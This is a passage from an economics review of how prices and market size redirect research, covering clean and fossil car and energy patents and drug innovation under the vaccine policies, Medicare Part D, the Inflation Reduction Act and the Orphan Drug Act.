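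Sousa (2025) is more pessimistic still. In *Relative Dirty Energy Prices and Clean Energy Consumption*, he used differences in the energy mix of American states to estimate an elasticity of 0.50 for the whole economy. If that is right, this model implies that a temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect on where research goes.

These estimates disagree by enough to change the model's prediction, and more data may not settle the matter, because ε itself can change. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that renewable energy is a close substitute for fossil energy if people can store and transport it efficiently. A factory, for example, needs a cheap battery to run easily on solar power at night. *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution* accounts for this with a model in which ε depends on how much clean energy the economy already uses. It seems reasonable to treat ε as above the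 threshold of 1 for electricity, and probably above 1.5, and as uncertain for the rest of the economy.

### What carmakers did when fuel became dearer

The car industry offers a more direct test, because petrol and electric cars are obvious rivals and patent offices classify their patents separately. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, collected car patents from 80 countries. To screen out trivial ones, they counted only inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. This left 6,419 clean patents, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 dirty ones, on internal combustion engines.

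Aghion and colleagues gave each firm its own fuel price by averaging prices from 25 countries, with more weight on larger economies and on countries where the firm filed patents. The weights came from patents filed between 1965 and 1985, while the outcomes came from 1986 to 2005. If they had used current patents, a firm that started selling electric cars in Norway and filed patents there would have changed its own fuel price. For five large carmakers, the weights generally matched where the firm sold its cars. The researchers also removed anything that affected all firms in the same year, such as a worldwide rise in the price of oil, so most of the remaining differences came from national fuel taxes.

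They estimated separate equations for clean and dirty patents. The table shows the percentage change in each type of patent associated with a 10 percent increase in the item in the left column.

| 10 percent more of | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's fuel price | +9.7 | −5.7 |
| The firm's own stock of clean patents | +3.1 | about 0 |
| The firm's own stock of dirty patents | +1.4 | +5.6 |
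| Other firms' clean patents in the countries where its inventors work | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| Other firms' dirty patents in those countries | −1.7 | +1.5 |

So dirty research did shrink when fuel prices rose. In 2005 the industry filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. At these elasticities, a 10 percent rise in fuel prices would have added about six clean patents and removed about five dirty ones, which looks much more like redirected research than extra research. In the 1980s, when the industry filed only about 10 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, the same price rise would have added one clean patent and removed five dirty ones, so the total would have fallen.

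Higher fuel prices reduce dirty patents, but only modestly. Halving them would take a fuel price about 3.4 times as high, if the elasticity of −0.565 held over such a large change. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about −0.28 to −0.85.

It isn't larger partly because "dirty" includes patents that make petrol engines more efficient, which Aghion and colleagues call grey. Expensive fuel makes petrol cars less attractive in general, but it makes efficient engines more attractive. When they separated the two, the elasticity was −0.83 for purely dirty patents and 0.28 for grey ones, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Firms therefore cut the research that high fuel prices had made less valuable and kept working on fuel efficiency.

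Countries with high fuel taxes may also care more about the climate, and that concern could drive both the taxes and the patents. Electricity prices offer a way to check. Concern about the climate would probably raise both fuel and electricity prices, but expensive electricity makes electric cars less attractive. Aghion and colleagues found that higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents, which is hard to explain as a side effect of concern about the climate, though the estimate was imprecise.

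Some of their other checks are less reassuring. When they restricted the analysis to 1991–2005, the effect on clean patents was still 0.81, but the effect on dirty patents shrank to −0.24 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Other statistical methods gave dirty elasticities from about −0.5 to −3. All the estimates are negative, which gives some confidence that dirty research falls, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

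Any comparison between firms can also exaggerate how much dirty research the world has lost. If Toyota drops an engine project because fuel has become expensive in its markets, a rival that sells elsewhere may take it up.

### How long does a firm's history matter?

The table shows that firms with more dirty knowledge do more dirty research, and that clean knowledge does not reduce dirty research. A carmaker with a large stock of combustion patents files more clean patents than a carmaker with few, and far more dirty ones. The patents of nearby firms add to this, because engineers learn from others in the same country.

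The estimates imply that such a lead would shrink over time. Aghion and colleagues calculated each firm's knowledge stock by adding its new patents to 80 percent of the previous year's stock, since old knowledge loses value. A firm that files 20 dirty patents every year ends up with a stock of 100. If a burst of research raised the stock to 200, the firm would have to file 40 patents a year to keep it there, but an elasticity of 0.557 implies that it would file only about 29. About half of the extra knowledge would be gone within seven years.

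Learning from other firms would slow this but, at the sizes in the table, wouldn't stop it. The car data therefore support strong persistence, a weaker result than the permanent lead in the 2012 model. One alternative method gave an elasticity slightly above 1 for dirty patents, which would make a lead self-sustaining, but Aghion and colleagues suspect that this method counts lasting differences between firms as effects of their history.

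They also used their estimates to simulate how much fuel prices would have to rise for the clean knowledge stock to overtake the dirty one. With 2005 prices and policies, clean knowledge caught up only well after 2030, and with a permanent 10 percent rise in fuel prices it was still behind in 2030. A permanent 40 percent rise brought the date forward to 2020. That is a large increase, but fuel prices rose by about as much in the 1990s. If the tax used to raise prices also reduced economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year, the date moved to 2022.

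When Aghion and colleagues held knowledge stocks fixed at their 2005 levels, the same 40 percent price rise had much less effect. Past inventions favor dirty research at first, but the clean inventions a tax brings about make further clean research easier. Aghion and colleagues assume that clean technology could compete without help once it overtakes dirty technology. But their simulations keep the price high throughout, so they don't test whether research would stay clean if a government removed the tax in 2021.

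### When gas undercut clean energy

The American shale gas boom pushed research away from green electricity. Power companies switched from coal to cheap gas, which pollutes less, so emissions fell at first. But cheap gas also competed with wind and solar power. Acemoglu, Hemous and colleagues (2019) reported in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* that green electricity innovation collapsed during the boom.

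In a later version of the study, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2023) adapted the 2012 model to include coal, gas and green energy, and fitted it to the American electricity sector. They modeled the boom as a sudden improvement in gas extraction technology. More gas power meant a larger market for gas-related inventions, so scientists moved from green to fossil research. With no climate policy, the economy fell into what they call a "fossil-fuel trap", in which research moves away from renewables in the long run and total emissions end up higher than without the boom. With carbon taxes and more generous green subsidies, the boom could have left people considerably better off.

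Green patents did fall, but the trap is a projection that depends on the model's strong path dependence. If a technological lead fades as quickly as the car estimates imply, cheap gas would delay clean energy for a decade or two rather than prevent it. The fall in patents may also have had other causes, such as expiring subsidies or cheap Chinese solar panels that drove American firms out of the business. Dugoua and Gerarden's estimates make it likely that gas prices caused some of the fall, but the drop they imply is well short of a collapse.

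Inventors did less solar research when a competing product became cheap, even though nobody had banned the research or taken away its funding. A society that wanted less research into a technology it feared could in principle use the same effect, by making a safer alternative so cheap that the feared technology had no customers. This would only work on researchers who hope to sell something, and the alternative would have to do the same job.

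### Fossil patents that did not fall

Some evidence contradicts the car study. In a 2026 article in *Empirica*, Çayır and Yeni examined energy patents in 17 European countries from 2000 to 2020. Higher energy prices were associated with more clean patents but had no significant effect on fossil ones. A country's accumulated fossil knowledge best explained its fossil patents. After countries joined the EU carbon market, they filed more fossil patents as well as more clean ones. Çayır and Yeni suggest that firms were defending themselves by improving the technology they already had.

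The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Purely dirty car patents fell while grey ones, if anything, rose. If many of a country's fossil patents are for making power stations more efficient, a rise in those could offset a fall in purely dirty patents and leave the total unchanged. Defensive research into efficiency also roughly fits the theory, because a firm that has to pay for its emissions gains from a turbine that burns less fuel.

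National data are a weaker test, too. Seventeen countries over 21 years provide at most 357 observations, compared with 68,240 in the car study, so a statistically insignificant result doesn't mean that the effect is zero. Most of these countries also entered the carbon market in 2005, so anything else that raised patenting in those years could look like an effect of the market. But the car study covers one industry, in which buyers see the price of fuel every week and can choose a different product, so fossil research in general may not respond as strongly. Dugoua and Moscona's patent counts, in which fossil and clean invention mostly grew together, also fit a weak response better than a strong one.

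### Where the extra clean research comes from

Crowding out is the loss of research in one field because money or researchers moved to another. Economists have usually treated it as a drawback of climate policy, since the lost research might have been valuable, but for anyone trying to suppress a technology, crowding out research on it is the goal.

In a 2012 article, *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Richard Newell examined whether energy research crowds out other research, both between industries and within firms. They found no sign that more energy research in one industry reduced research spending in others. Within firms, however, they found that companies that filed more alternative-energy patents filed fewer patents of other kinds. The evidence suggested that these companies changed direction because the new work was more profitable, not because they were short of money.

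This fits the results from the car industry reasonably well. A carmaker has a limited number of engineers who understand drivetrains, so a battery project takes some of them away from combustion engines, while a start-up that hires battery chemists straight from university does not. Subsidies to companies already working on the unwanted technology might therefore displace more of it than subsidies to newcomers, although the newcomers may be better at the new technology. It also matters which research the firm gives up, because the "patents of other kinds" may not be the ones that anybody wanted to stop.

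Crowding out is more complicated when the research a policy favours builds on the research it discourages. Eric Donald studied clean inventions that build on dirty ones in 2023. A hybrid car, for example, still needs a petrol engine. The car data also show slight evidence of this link, since firms with more combustion patents file somewhat more clean patents. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for some borrowing between the fields, and their main results hold as long as clean research can eventually advance without new dirty knowledge. If it can't, a policy that shrank dirty research would also slow the development of its replacement. Borrowing can also help a transition, because a firm that knows a lot about combustion doesn't have to start from nothing when it switches to clean research.

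Research can also shrink in one country and grow in another. Hémous describes a model he published in 2016 in which one group of countries taxes carbon and the rest of the world doesn't. Heavy industry moves to the countries without the tax, which gives them a larger market for dirty machines. Their scientists then do more dirty research, and global emissions can rise. The outcome improves if the taxing countries combine subsidies for clean technology with a tax on trade, which lets them keep their heavy industry while they develop clean ways to run it. The other countries may eventually switch as well, once they can copy technology better than their own.

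## How strongly does a larger market pull in new drugs?

The reward for inventing a new drug depends mostly on how many people have the disease and how much they, their insurers or their governments will pay, whereas the reward for inventing a more efficient engine depends heavily on the price of the fuel it saves. Economists use "market size" to mean the revenue that a successful product can be expected to earn over its life. Market size changes when a population ages or a government alters what its health insurance covers.

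The two best-known estimates of how many more new drugs a 1 percent larger market brings are about 4 percent and 0.23 percent. The two studies measure the market differently, and adjusting for that lowers the larger estimate to about 1 percent. Without the adjustment, the larger estimate implies that halving the market for a type of drug would eliminate 94 percent of new drugs of that type, compared with 15 percent under the smaller estimate.

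### Drugs for ageing baby boomers

Because good drugs create their own sales, *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used changes in market size that came from the ageing of the American population. Drug research had not caused these changes, since a heart drug released in 1985 could not have affected how many children were born in 1950.

They started with surveys from 1996 to 1998 that covered about 28,000 people a year and recorded what each person spent on medicines. From these they worked out how much of its income each age group spent on each of 33 categories of drug. They then calculated what they call the potential market for a category:

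potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × total income of the group)

Because the spending shares stay fixed, this figure changes only when the number or income of people at each age changes, not when a better drug persuades people to spend more. Suppose middle-aged people spend 1 percent of their income on a drug category and everyone else spends 0.5 percent. If middle-aged people's share of the country's income rises from 40 to 50 percent, and total income stays the same, the potential market grows by about 7 percent.

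Acemoglu and Linn compared these markets with American drug approvals from 1970 to 2000. They tracked changes within each category over time, after removing anything that affected all categories in a given five-year period, such as a slowdown at the regulator.

| Type of drug | Approvals, 1970–2000 | Increase in approvals for a 1% larger potential market |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 5,374 | 6.15% |
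| Generics | 3,171 | 11.81% |
| Non-generics | 2,203 | 3.82% |
| New molecular entities (also counted in non-generics) | 442 | 3.54%, or 5.75% for the market five years later |

Generics account for much of the 6 percent figure, but they are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, so they aren't inventions. Non-generics are a better measure, though they include new versions of existing medicines, such as a slow-release pill. The number of new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, seems to depend most strongly on the size of the market five years after approval. This makes sense because companies can predict that a population will age. Research typically begins 10 to 15 years before approval, so Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies react to changes they expect 10 to 20 years ahead.

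Most of their checks gave similar answers, but a few didn't. The estimate for non-generics fell to 1.81 when they weighted small and large drug categories equally, and to 1.72 when they left out antibiotics. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The estimate also changed between drafts, and a January 2004 version put the response of non-generics at about 5 percent.

These elasticities mainly describe how companies divide their research between diseases. When Acemoglu and Linn did not control for changes shared by all categories, their estimate for non-generics fell from 3.82 to 0.22. So when the whole drug market grew, the total number of new drugs rose much less than the shifts between categories would suggest. They warn that regulation and other things also changed over those 30 years, so 0.22 isn't a reliable estimate of the effect on total research. Still, much of the extra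 research in growing categories could have come at the expense of shrinking ones.

### Sales in fourteen countries

Pierre Dubois, whose 2025 review of drug incentives came up earlier, had worked on the same question with three other economists. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used what drugs actually earned. They had sales data from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, including the United States, Japan, China and Brazil. Since 11 years is shorter than a drug's commercial life, they filled in the missing years from the typical rise and fall of sales in the same class of medicine. (Pfizer helped to fund a research institute to which two of the four economists belonged.)

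The study counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active ingredient, and grouped them into periods of about four years. To isolate the effect of market size on research, it used only the part of revenue predicted by population, national income and deaths from each disease.

Their headline elasticity is 0.23, so a market with 10 percent more revenue would attract about 2.3 percent more new drugs. This is an average of separate estimates for different disease classes. When they required the elasticity to be the same for every class, their preferred estimate was only 0.10, and results ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on the method.

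At an elasticity of 0.23, attracting one more drug takes about 4.3 times the revenue that an average new drug earns. Dubois and colleagues put this at a little under $2.5 billion over the drug's life, after discounting later sales, which is equivalent to $203 million a year for 20 years. They compare this with estimates from the time that developing a drug cost roughly $800 million to $1 billion, including the cost of failures. If manufacturing and marketing use up half of revenue, a new drug needs sales of $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even, so $2.5 billion is a bit high but believable.

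Price competition alone can't explain why the number of new drugs grows more slowly than revenue. In a simple model that Dubois and colleagues use, four times as many patients support only twice as many drugs, because rival drugs push prices down. But revenue also only doubles, so the number of drugs still grows in proportion to revenue. An elasticity below 1 means that each additional drug costs more to develop. Companies may be spending more to make their drugs better than the competition, or they may have already found the easier treatments.

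### Why 4 and 0.23 are closer than they look

Suppose companies would have introduced 100 new drugs for a group of diseases, but the market for those drugs halves. They would still introduce about 85 if the elasticity is 0.23, but only about 6 if it is 4.

That second number comes from misusing Acemoglu and Linn's estimate of 4, which refers to the potential market rather than the actual one. Using separate data from doctors' offices, they found that actual use of a category of drugs grew by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of growth in its potential market. More people were reaching a given age, and people of that age were also taking more of these medicines. Dividing the exact estimate for new drugs, 3.82, by the exact figure for use, 4.06, gives an elasticity of about 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.87 for new molecular entities. At 0.94, halving the actual market would leave about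 52 new drugs out of 100, a loss of roughly half, which is much more than 15 percent but far less than 94 percent.

The conversion is rough because the 4.06 has a wide margin of error and measures how often doctors' patients used drugs, not what anyone paid for them. The arrival of better drugs may also have caused some of the growth in use, a problem that using the potential market was meant to avoid.

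A fourfold gap remains, and some of the obvious explanations explain little of it. Acemoglu and Linn got nearly the same result for new molecular entities as for all non-generics, so counting minor reformulations can't be the main reason. Their estimates also stayed close to 3.3 when they added the populations of western Europe and Japan to the American one, so the choice of countries probably isn't the main reason either. But Dubois and colleagues suggest that drugs earn higher margins in America, which could make companies respond more to the American market.

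The difference in period may matter more, because new drugs became more expensive to develop over time. Acemoglu and Linn's data on approvals begin in 1970, while Dubois and colleagues cover drugs with patents from 1977 to 2007. Dubois and colleagues' method could also push their estimate down. They define the market as the revenue of the new drugs themselves, so one blockbuster can greatly enlarge a market without adding a second drug to the count. Using population and deaths to predict revenue should correct for this, but only if the predictions are good.

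Most later work is closer to Dubois and colleagues' estimate. Their review of other research reports that Abdulkadir Civan and Michael Maloney found an elasticity of about 0.5 between expected prices and the number of drugs in development. Frank Lichtenberg found that having 1 percent more cancer patients was associated with 0.58 percent more chemotherapy treatments, although another of his estimates, for the overall burden of disease, was 1.3. Dubois and colleagues also object that an elasticity of 4 would mean drugs become cheaper to invent as companies invent more of them, which does not fit the modern industry. This is a good argument against applying the elasticity of 4 to revenue, but not against Acemoglu and Linn's own conclusion that the number of new drugs grows roughly in proportion to the actual market.

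For a change in actual revenue, an elasticity between about 0.2 and 1 seems reasonable, and the lower half of that range seems more likely for drugs with new active ingredients.

### Three American vaccine policies

Ageing changes a market slowly. Governments can change one overnight, which makes it easier to see when companies respond and what they do first.

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected manufacturers from lawsuits over childhood vaccines, including those for polio and measles. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began to pay for flu shots. None of these policies was meant to encourage research. Finkelstein compared the six affected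 vaccines with vaccines for up to 26 other diseases, which shared much of their science.

Companies started 1.2 to 1.3 more clinical trials a year for each affected disease than they otherwise would have. That increase was about two and a half times the average before the policies, which was about 0.5 trials a year. It began about a year after each policy started and lasted through the end of the data in 1999. Finkelstein found no sign that companies had moved the trials from other vaccines.

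The response looks much smaller when measured in dollars. The hepatitis B recommendation was worth about $518 million a year in expected sales and the flu policy about $98 million, while a clinical trial cost about $16 million. Companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research and development for each extra dollar of expected annual revenue.

Vaccine approvals didn't change in the first six years, but from the seventh year regulators approved 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each affected disease. The delay fits the seven or eight years that a vaccine usually needs to get from its first human trial to approval.

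But Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. Her explanation is that companies already had candidate vaccines they had shelved because the market looked too small. This also explains why they could start trials so quickly, and why firms that already sold vaccines supplied nearly all of the early increase. Her evidence is weaker for early research than for trials, because her data on animal tests were incomplete and scientists patent relatively little basic vaccine research.

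Some of the new research was also of little use to patients. The hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95 percent effective, so the extra trials mostly helped companies compete for each other's customers. The flu vaccine had much more room for improvement. In 2003 regulators approved a nasal version that was 85 percent effective in healthy adults, compared with 58 percent for the older vaccine. Finkelstein's estimates suggest that the 1993 policy was responsible for this new version.

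All of these policies were for diseases that already had a vaccine, so they can't show how companies would respond to a promise to buy a vaccine that nobody has invented.

### Medicare pays for prescriptions

Until 2006, Medicare covered drugs given in hospitals and doctors' offices but not ordinary prescriptions. Congress passed a law in December 2003 to add prescription coverage, known as Part D, which greatly enlarged the market for medicines that older people take.

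*Market size and innovation* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, 2013) compared types of drugs that older people use often with types they rarely use. Clinical trials increased most for the types where Medicare patients made up more of the market. According to Dubois and colleagues, the results imply that a 1 percent larger market leads to 2.8 percent more early-stage trials. Their own estimate is far lower, at 0.23 percent, but it measures new drugs rather than trials. If companies respond to a bigger market by testing weaker candidates, the number of trials can jump while the number of approvals hardly changes. Higher sales also gave drug companies more cash to spend immediately, which may have increased trials regardless of what the companies expected to earn later.

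Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, tested whether the larger drug market created by Medicare Part D also led to more scientific research on disease. They sorted scientific papers and drug projects into 129 groups of diseases and followed them for about a decade. The number of drug candidates for Alzheimer's disease, which mostly affects older people, rose from about 20 to 60. The number for inflammatory skin diseases, which Part D affected much less, did not rise similarly. The numbers of scientific papers on the two continued to follow parallel trends.

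This was true of diseases in general. A disease with one standard deviation more exposure to Part D, a fairly typical difference between diseases, had 20.2 percent more drug development. It had only 6.9 percent more scientific papers, which Byrski and colleagues couldn't distinguish from no change. Only company scientists clearly published more, by 22.7 percent in the tenth year. Their extra papers came mainly from applied work, such as trials, and their basic research didn't increase.

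Byrski and colleagues cite work by Dranove and colleagues, who found that the increase in trials after Part D came from less scientifically novel drugs.

Earlier-stage research may still respond to something other than profit. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen found in 2011 that scientists published more on diseases that became more common, but couldn't tell whether the scientists were pursuing money or wanted to help more patients. Part D increased what people could pay without increasing the number of sick people, and it had little effect on papers, which suggests that academic scientists care more about the number of patients. The ageing of the baby boomers is a possible counterexample, because it did change the number of patients. Acemoglu and Linn reported in a 2003 draft that patents showed no statistically clear response to it, though they had trouble matching patents to types of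 drug.

Part D may have increased total research as well as moving it towards older patients. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* finds that drug companies' innovation rose relative to that of firms in other industries between 2004 and 2007. The financial crisis makes later years hard to interpret.

### When Medicare began to negotiate prices

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a test in the other direction, because it lets Medicare negotiate lower prices for some of its most expensive drugs. Frank and Graham (2025) explain in *Research and Development Intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act’s Prescription Drug Provisions* that a drug must have Medicare sales above $200 million a year, and that the lower price can begin nine years after approval for small-molecule drugs (usually pills) or 13 years after approval for biologics (drugs made using living cells).

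The cuts are large for the drugs Medicare selects. If the first ten negotiated prices had applied in 2023, net spending would have been 22 percent lower, according to ISPOR's *The Inflation Reduction Act and Medicare Drug Pricing*. BioWorld reported a 44 percent reduction for the second group.

Official forecasters nevertheless expected little effect on new drugs. Congress's budget office, CBO (2023), estimated that the law would prevent 13 new drugs over 30 years. That is less than 1 percent of the total if American regulators keep approving around 50 a year, as they have recently. Gregg Girvan of the think tank FREOPP calculated in *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D* that the first ten negotiated prices alone would lead to 0.62 fewer new drugs.

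The forecasts are low partly because the cuts come late. A drug might earn 20 percent of its lifetime revenue from Medicare, about the median for the companies that Frank and Graham studied, with a quarter of that coming after negotiation begins. A 44 percent cut to that quarter would reduce the drug's lifetime revenue by only 2.2 percent. At an elasticity of 0.23, companies would develop about 0.5 percent fewer drugs of this kind, and at an elasticity of 1 about 2.2 percent fewer. Even at an elasticity of 4, they would develop only about 8.5 percent fewer. A drug that mainly treats older people would lose more revenue.

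The law also may not have made the Medicare market smaller. It limited what patients pay for prescriptions to $2,000 a year, which encourages them to fill more. In July 2026, CBO reported that negotiation and related price limits had saved less than it expected, while people had used more drugs. If Medicare buys more drugs at lower prices, companies' total revenue could rise or fall.

Drug companies have described the law differently to different audiences. Frank and Graham quote the industry's trade group telling a court that the law would come "at the cost of drastically slowing innovation". In 2024, AstraZeneca's finance chief told investors that the effect would be manageable.

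Frank and Graham then tested whether research spending fell more at companies that depended more on Medicare in 2019. It didn't, and by the end of 2024 those companies had, if anything, increased research more than the others. The difference was statistically clear for research spending itself but not for spending as a share of revenue. Their work received funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports lower drug prices.

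A serious weakness of the comparison is that nearly every company in it sold drugs that could face negotiation. If all of them had cut research by the same proportion, Frank and Graham would have found no effect. They also studied only large, publicly traded companies, while small firms do much of the early discovery and may have more trouble raising money.

Two studies funded by the drug industry found declines in a narrower kind of research, trials that test whether an already approved drug treats other diseases. The National Pharmaceutical Council's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) reported that companies started fewer of these trials after the law passed, while government-funded trials didn't decline. The fall was larger for small-molecule drugs. The data covered trials that began between July 2014 and June 2025, according to Becaris Publishing. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern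 for cancer drugs, as The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Postapproval Cancer Trials Fell After Inflation Reduction Act* reported. Both studies used the same trial database, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

The industry's funding is a reason for caution, but the finding makes economic sense. The countdown to the lower price starts when regulators first approve a drug, and it doesn't restart when they approve another use. If a company wins approval for a cancer pill in 2026 and shows in 2032 that it also works against a second cancer, it may have only three years to sell it for that use before the price falls in 2035. A biologic would have seven years. The larger decline for small molecules is therefore what we would expect if the law was responsible, and a general shortage of research money would explain it less well.

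A fall in these trials is also compatible with Frank and Graham's results, because a company can move money from follow-up trials to new drugs without changing its total research budget. Patients could still lose useful treatments, since a new use for an old drug can matter as much as a new drug.

The law also exempts some drugs for rare diseases, and Congress later widened the exemption at an estimated cost to Medicare of $8.8 billion over ten years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*. The exemption gives companies another reason to shift their research toward rare diseases, which they could do without reducing the total amount of research.

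## What did the Orphan Drug Act's incentives produce?

Congress was paying companies to develop rare-disease drugs long before it exempted some of those drugs from price negotiation. Developing a drug costs about the same however few people have the disease, so a company that expects few customers may never recover its costs. In the decade before 1983, companies marketed only about ten drugs for rare diseases, and some companies never finished testing promising ones. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies several new incentives to work on rare diseases. Slightly more common diseases did not qualify, so economists can use them for comparison.

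According to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019), the law at first covered any disease so rare that American sales couldn't be expected to cover the cost of a drug. Companies found this hard to prove, and in 1984 Congress switched to a simple limit of 200,000 American patients. The number was somewhat arbitrary, since it came from estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

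Most of the law's benefits are push incentives. A tax credit originally covered 50 percent of the cost of clinical trials, and Congress cut it to 25 percent in 2017. Companies can also apply for research grants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waives its application fee. The main pull incentive is seven years of exclusive sales, during which the FDA won't approve another company's version of the same drug for the same disease. At first only drugs without patents qualified, but a 1985 amendment made patented drugs eligible too, according to the review *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*.

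### Trials before and after the law

Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, found that the law increased clinical trials for rare diseases. In an earlier and longer version, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, Yin (2006) counted new trials for 1,023 diseases that stayed below the 200,000-patient limit and 148 uncommon diseases that stayed above it.

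| Period | New trials a year, rare diseases | New trials a year, more common diseases | Estimated effect of the law on rare-disease trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1983 | 11 | 19 | – |
| 1984–1986 | 47 | 27 | +182% |
| 1987–1989 | 68 | 71 | +56% |
| 1990–1994 | 90 | 95 | +55% |

The average effect over the 11 years was 68 percent. This is a large response, but much smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. By the early 1990s companies were starting eight times as many trials for rare diseases as they had before the law, but they were also starting five times as many for diseases that the law didn't cover. (Some of this growth may not be real, because the trade journal that Yin used was getting longer.)

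Even the 68 percent could be too high. Rare-disease trials had already risen from 7 in 1981 to 16 in 1983, faster than trials for the other group, and three years of data are too few to tell whether that would have continued. The estimate would also be too high if companies had moved money from the more common diseases to the rare ones. There is no obvious sign of this, since trials for the more common diseases kept growing, but they might have grown faster without the law.

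Yin's second test avoids some of these problems. Six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and AIDS, passed 200,000 patients in the early 1990s and stopped qualifying for the incentives. New trials for them fell by about 30 percent relative to trials for rare diseases with similar numbers of patients. Companies therefore seem to have responded to losing the incentives as well as to gaining them.

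### Why the rarest diseases gained least

Yin also separated diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients from those with 100,000 to 200,000. For the more common diseases, new trials rose to about four and a half times the number he would otherwise have expected, and were still about three times the expected number a decade later. For the rarer diseases, new trials more than doubled in the first three years, but the later increase was only about 40 percent, which he couldn't distinguish from zero.

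He concludes that companies resumed work on unfinished drugs for very rare diseases when the government offered to share the cost, and then had few new ones to test. Finkelstein explained the early rise in vaccine trials in much the same way.

Suppose that inventing a drug costs $30 million in the laboratory and $20 million in trials. The original credit reduces the cost of trials to $10 million, but it doesn't pay for laboratory work or increase the drug's sales. If a drug for a very rare disease would earn $15 million before these costs, a company will now finish testing one it already has, but it won't spend $40 million to invent another. If the drug would earn $45 million, the credit makes inventing it profitable by reducing the total cost from $50 million to $40 million.

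This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The group of more common diseases included only nine, and a statistical test couldn't rule out that the law had the same effect on both groups.

Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile (2020), in *R&D and market size*, found a similar pattern over a much longer period. They counted orphan designations, the FDA decisions that make a drug eligible for the incentives, from 1983 to 2016. The gap in yearly designations between the most common and the rarest of these diseases was 5.6 times larger after 2008 than in the law's first decade. Their model helps to explain why. Leaving out a term for each company's particular circumstances, it is

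expected profit = p × M × n × (1 + z) − (1 − p × γ) × I

where I is what the company spends on research, p is the chance that the spending earns a designation, and n is the number of patients. M is the revenue per patient that the company can then expect, allowing for the chance that the drug still fails. A pull incentive adds a share z to revenue, and a push incentive refunds a share γ of the research cost.

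If a drug earns $10,000 per patient and exclusivity adds 20 percent to that, exclusivity is worth $200 million for a disease with 100,000 patients but only $2 million for one with 1,000. So exclusivity doesn't fix the problem Yin found with tax credits. Gamba and colleagues suggest relying more on push incentives, or making the incentives depend on how rare the disease is. As of November 2026, nearly 95 percent of rare-disease patients had no approved treatment, according to the FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026).

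### Turning common diseases into rare ones

A company can also qualify by defining a rare disease within a common one. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but fewer than 200,000 Americans are in its late stages, and Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained orphan status for a drug to treat late-stage patients. Titan may have expected the drug to help other Parkinson's patients too. If the FDA had approved it, doctors could have prescribed it to those patients, although Titan couldn't have advertised that use.

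By June 2003 the FDA had granted 1,228 orphan designations, 286 of them for parts of diseases that were not themselves rare. Yin asked how many of these 286 reflected better-targeted medicine and how many were attempts to collect the subsidy, a practice he calls balkanization. A company seeking the subsidy gains nothing by dividing a disease that is already rare. It also has less reason to divide a very common one, because the lost advertising would cost more than the credit is worth. The incentive to divide should therefore be strongest for diseases with just over 200,000 patients.

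After the Orphan Drug Act passed, trials for qualifying subgroups rose by 462 percent for diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients, relative to diseases with more. When diseases grew past the Act's 200,000-patient limit, trials for the whole disease fell, but trials for subgroups that still qualified nearly quadrupled. That last estimate is rough because it comes from only three diseases. Doctors prescribed drugs approved for a subgroup of patients with a common disease about three times as often as other orphan drugs approved for equally small groups, which suggests that many of the prescriptions went to patients outside the approved group.

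Yin estimates that the law produced about 269 extra trials, of which 67, or 25 percent, were balkanization, meaning that companies defined a disease narrowly to qualify for the subsidy. Companies would have run at least 28 of those 67 trials anyway under a broader label. The rest were new research, but on drugs whose real market was too large to qualify. He also estimates that about as many approved drugs were for genuine subgroups, such as patients with a particular genetic type of a disease, so not every narrow definition was a trick.

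When an incentive depends on a drug's category, companies benefit from qualifying for that category, and rewriting the drug's description is usually cheaper than changing the research. The FDA can check how many people have late-stage Parkinson's, but it can't easily tell who a company expects to buy the drug. Yin suggests charging a fee when sales outside the approved group pass a set level, though the fee would also discourage companies from finding real new uses.

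Regulators can also define orphan drugs more strictly, as Europe does. In *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, Martin and colleagues examined 814 American orphan approvals from 2011 to 2023. Only 29 percent also had European approval as orphan drugs, and another 38 percent had ordinary European approval. European rules are stricter about cancer subgroups defined by a biomarker, a measurable trait such as a mutation, and require a significant benefit over existing treatments.

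### Drugs prescribed and early deaths

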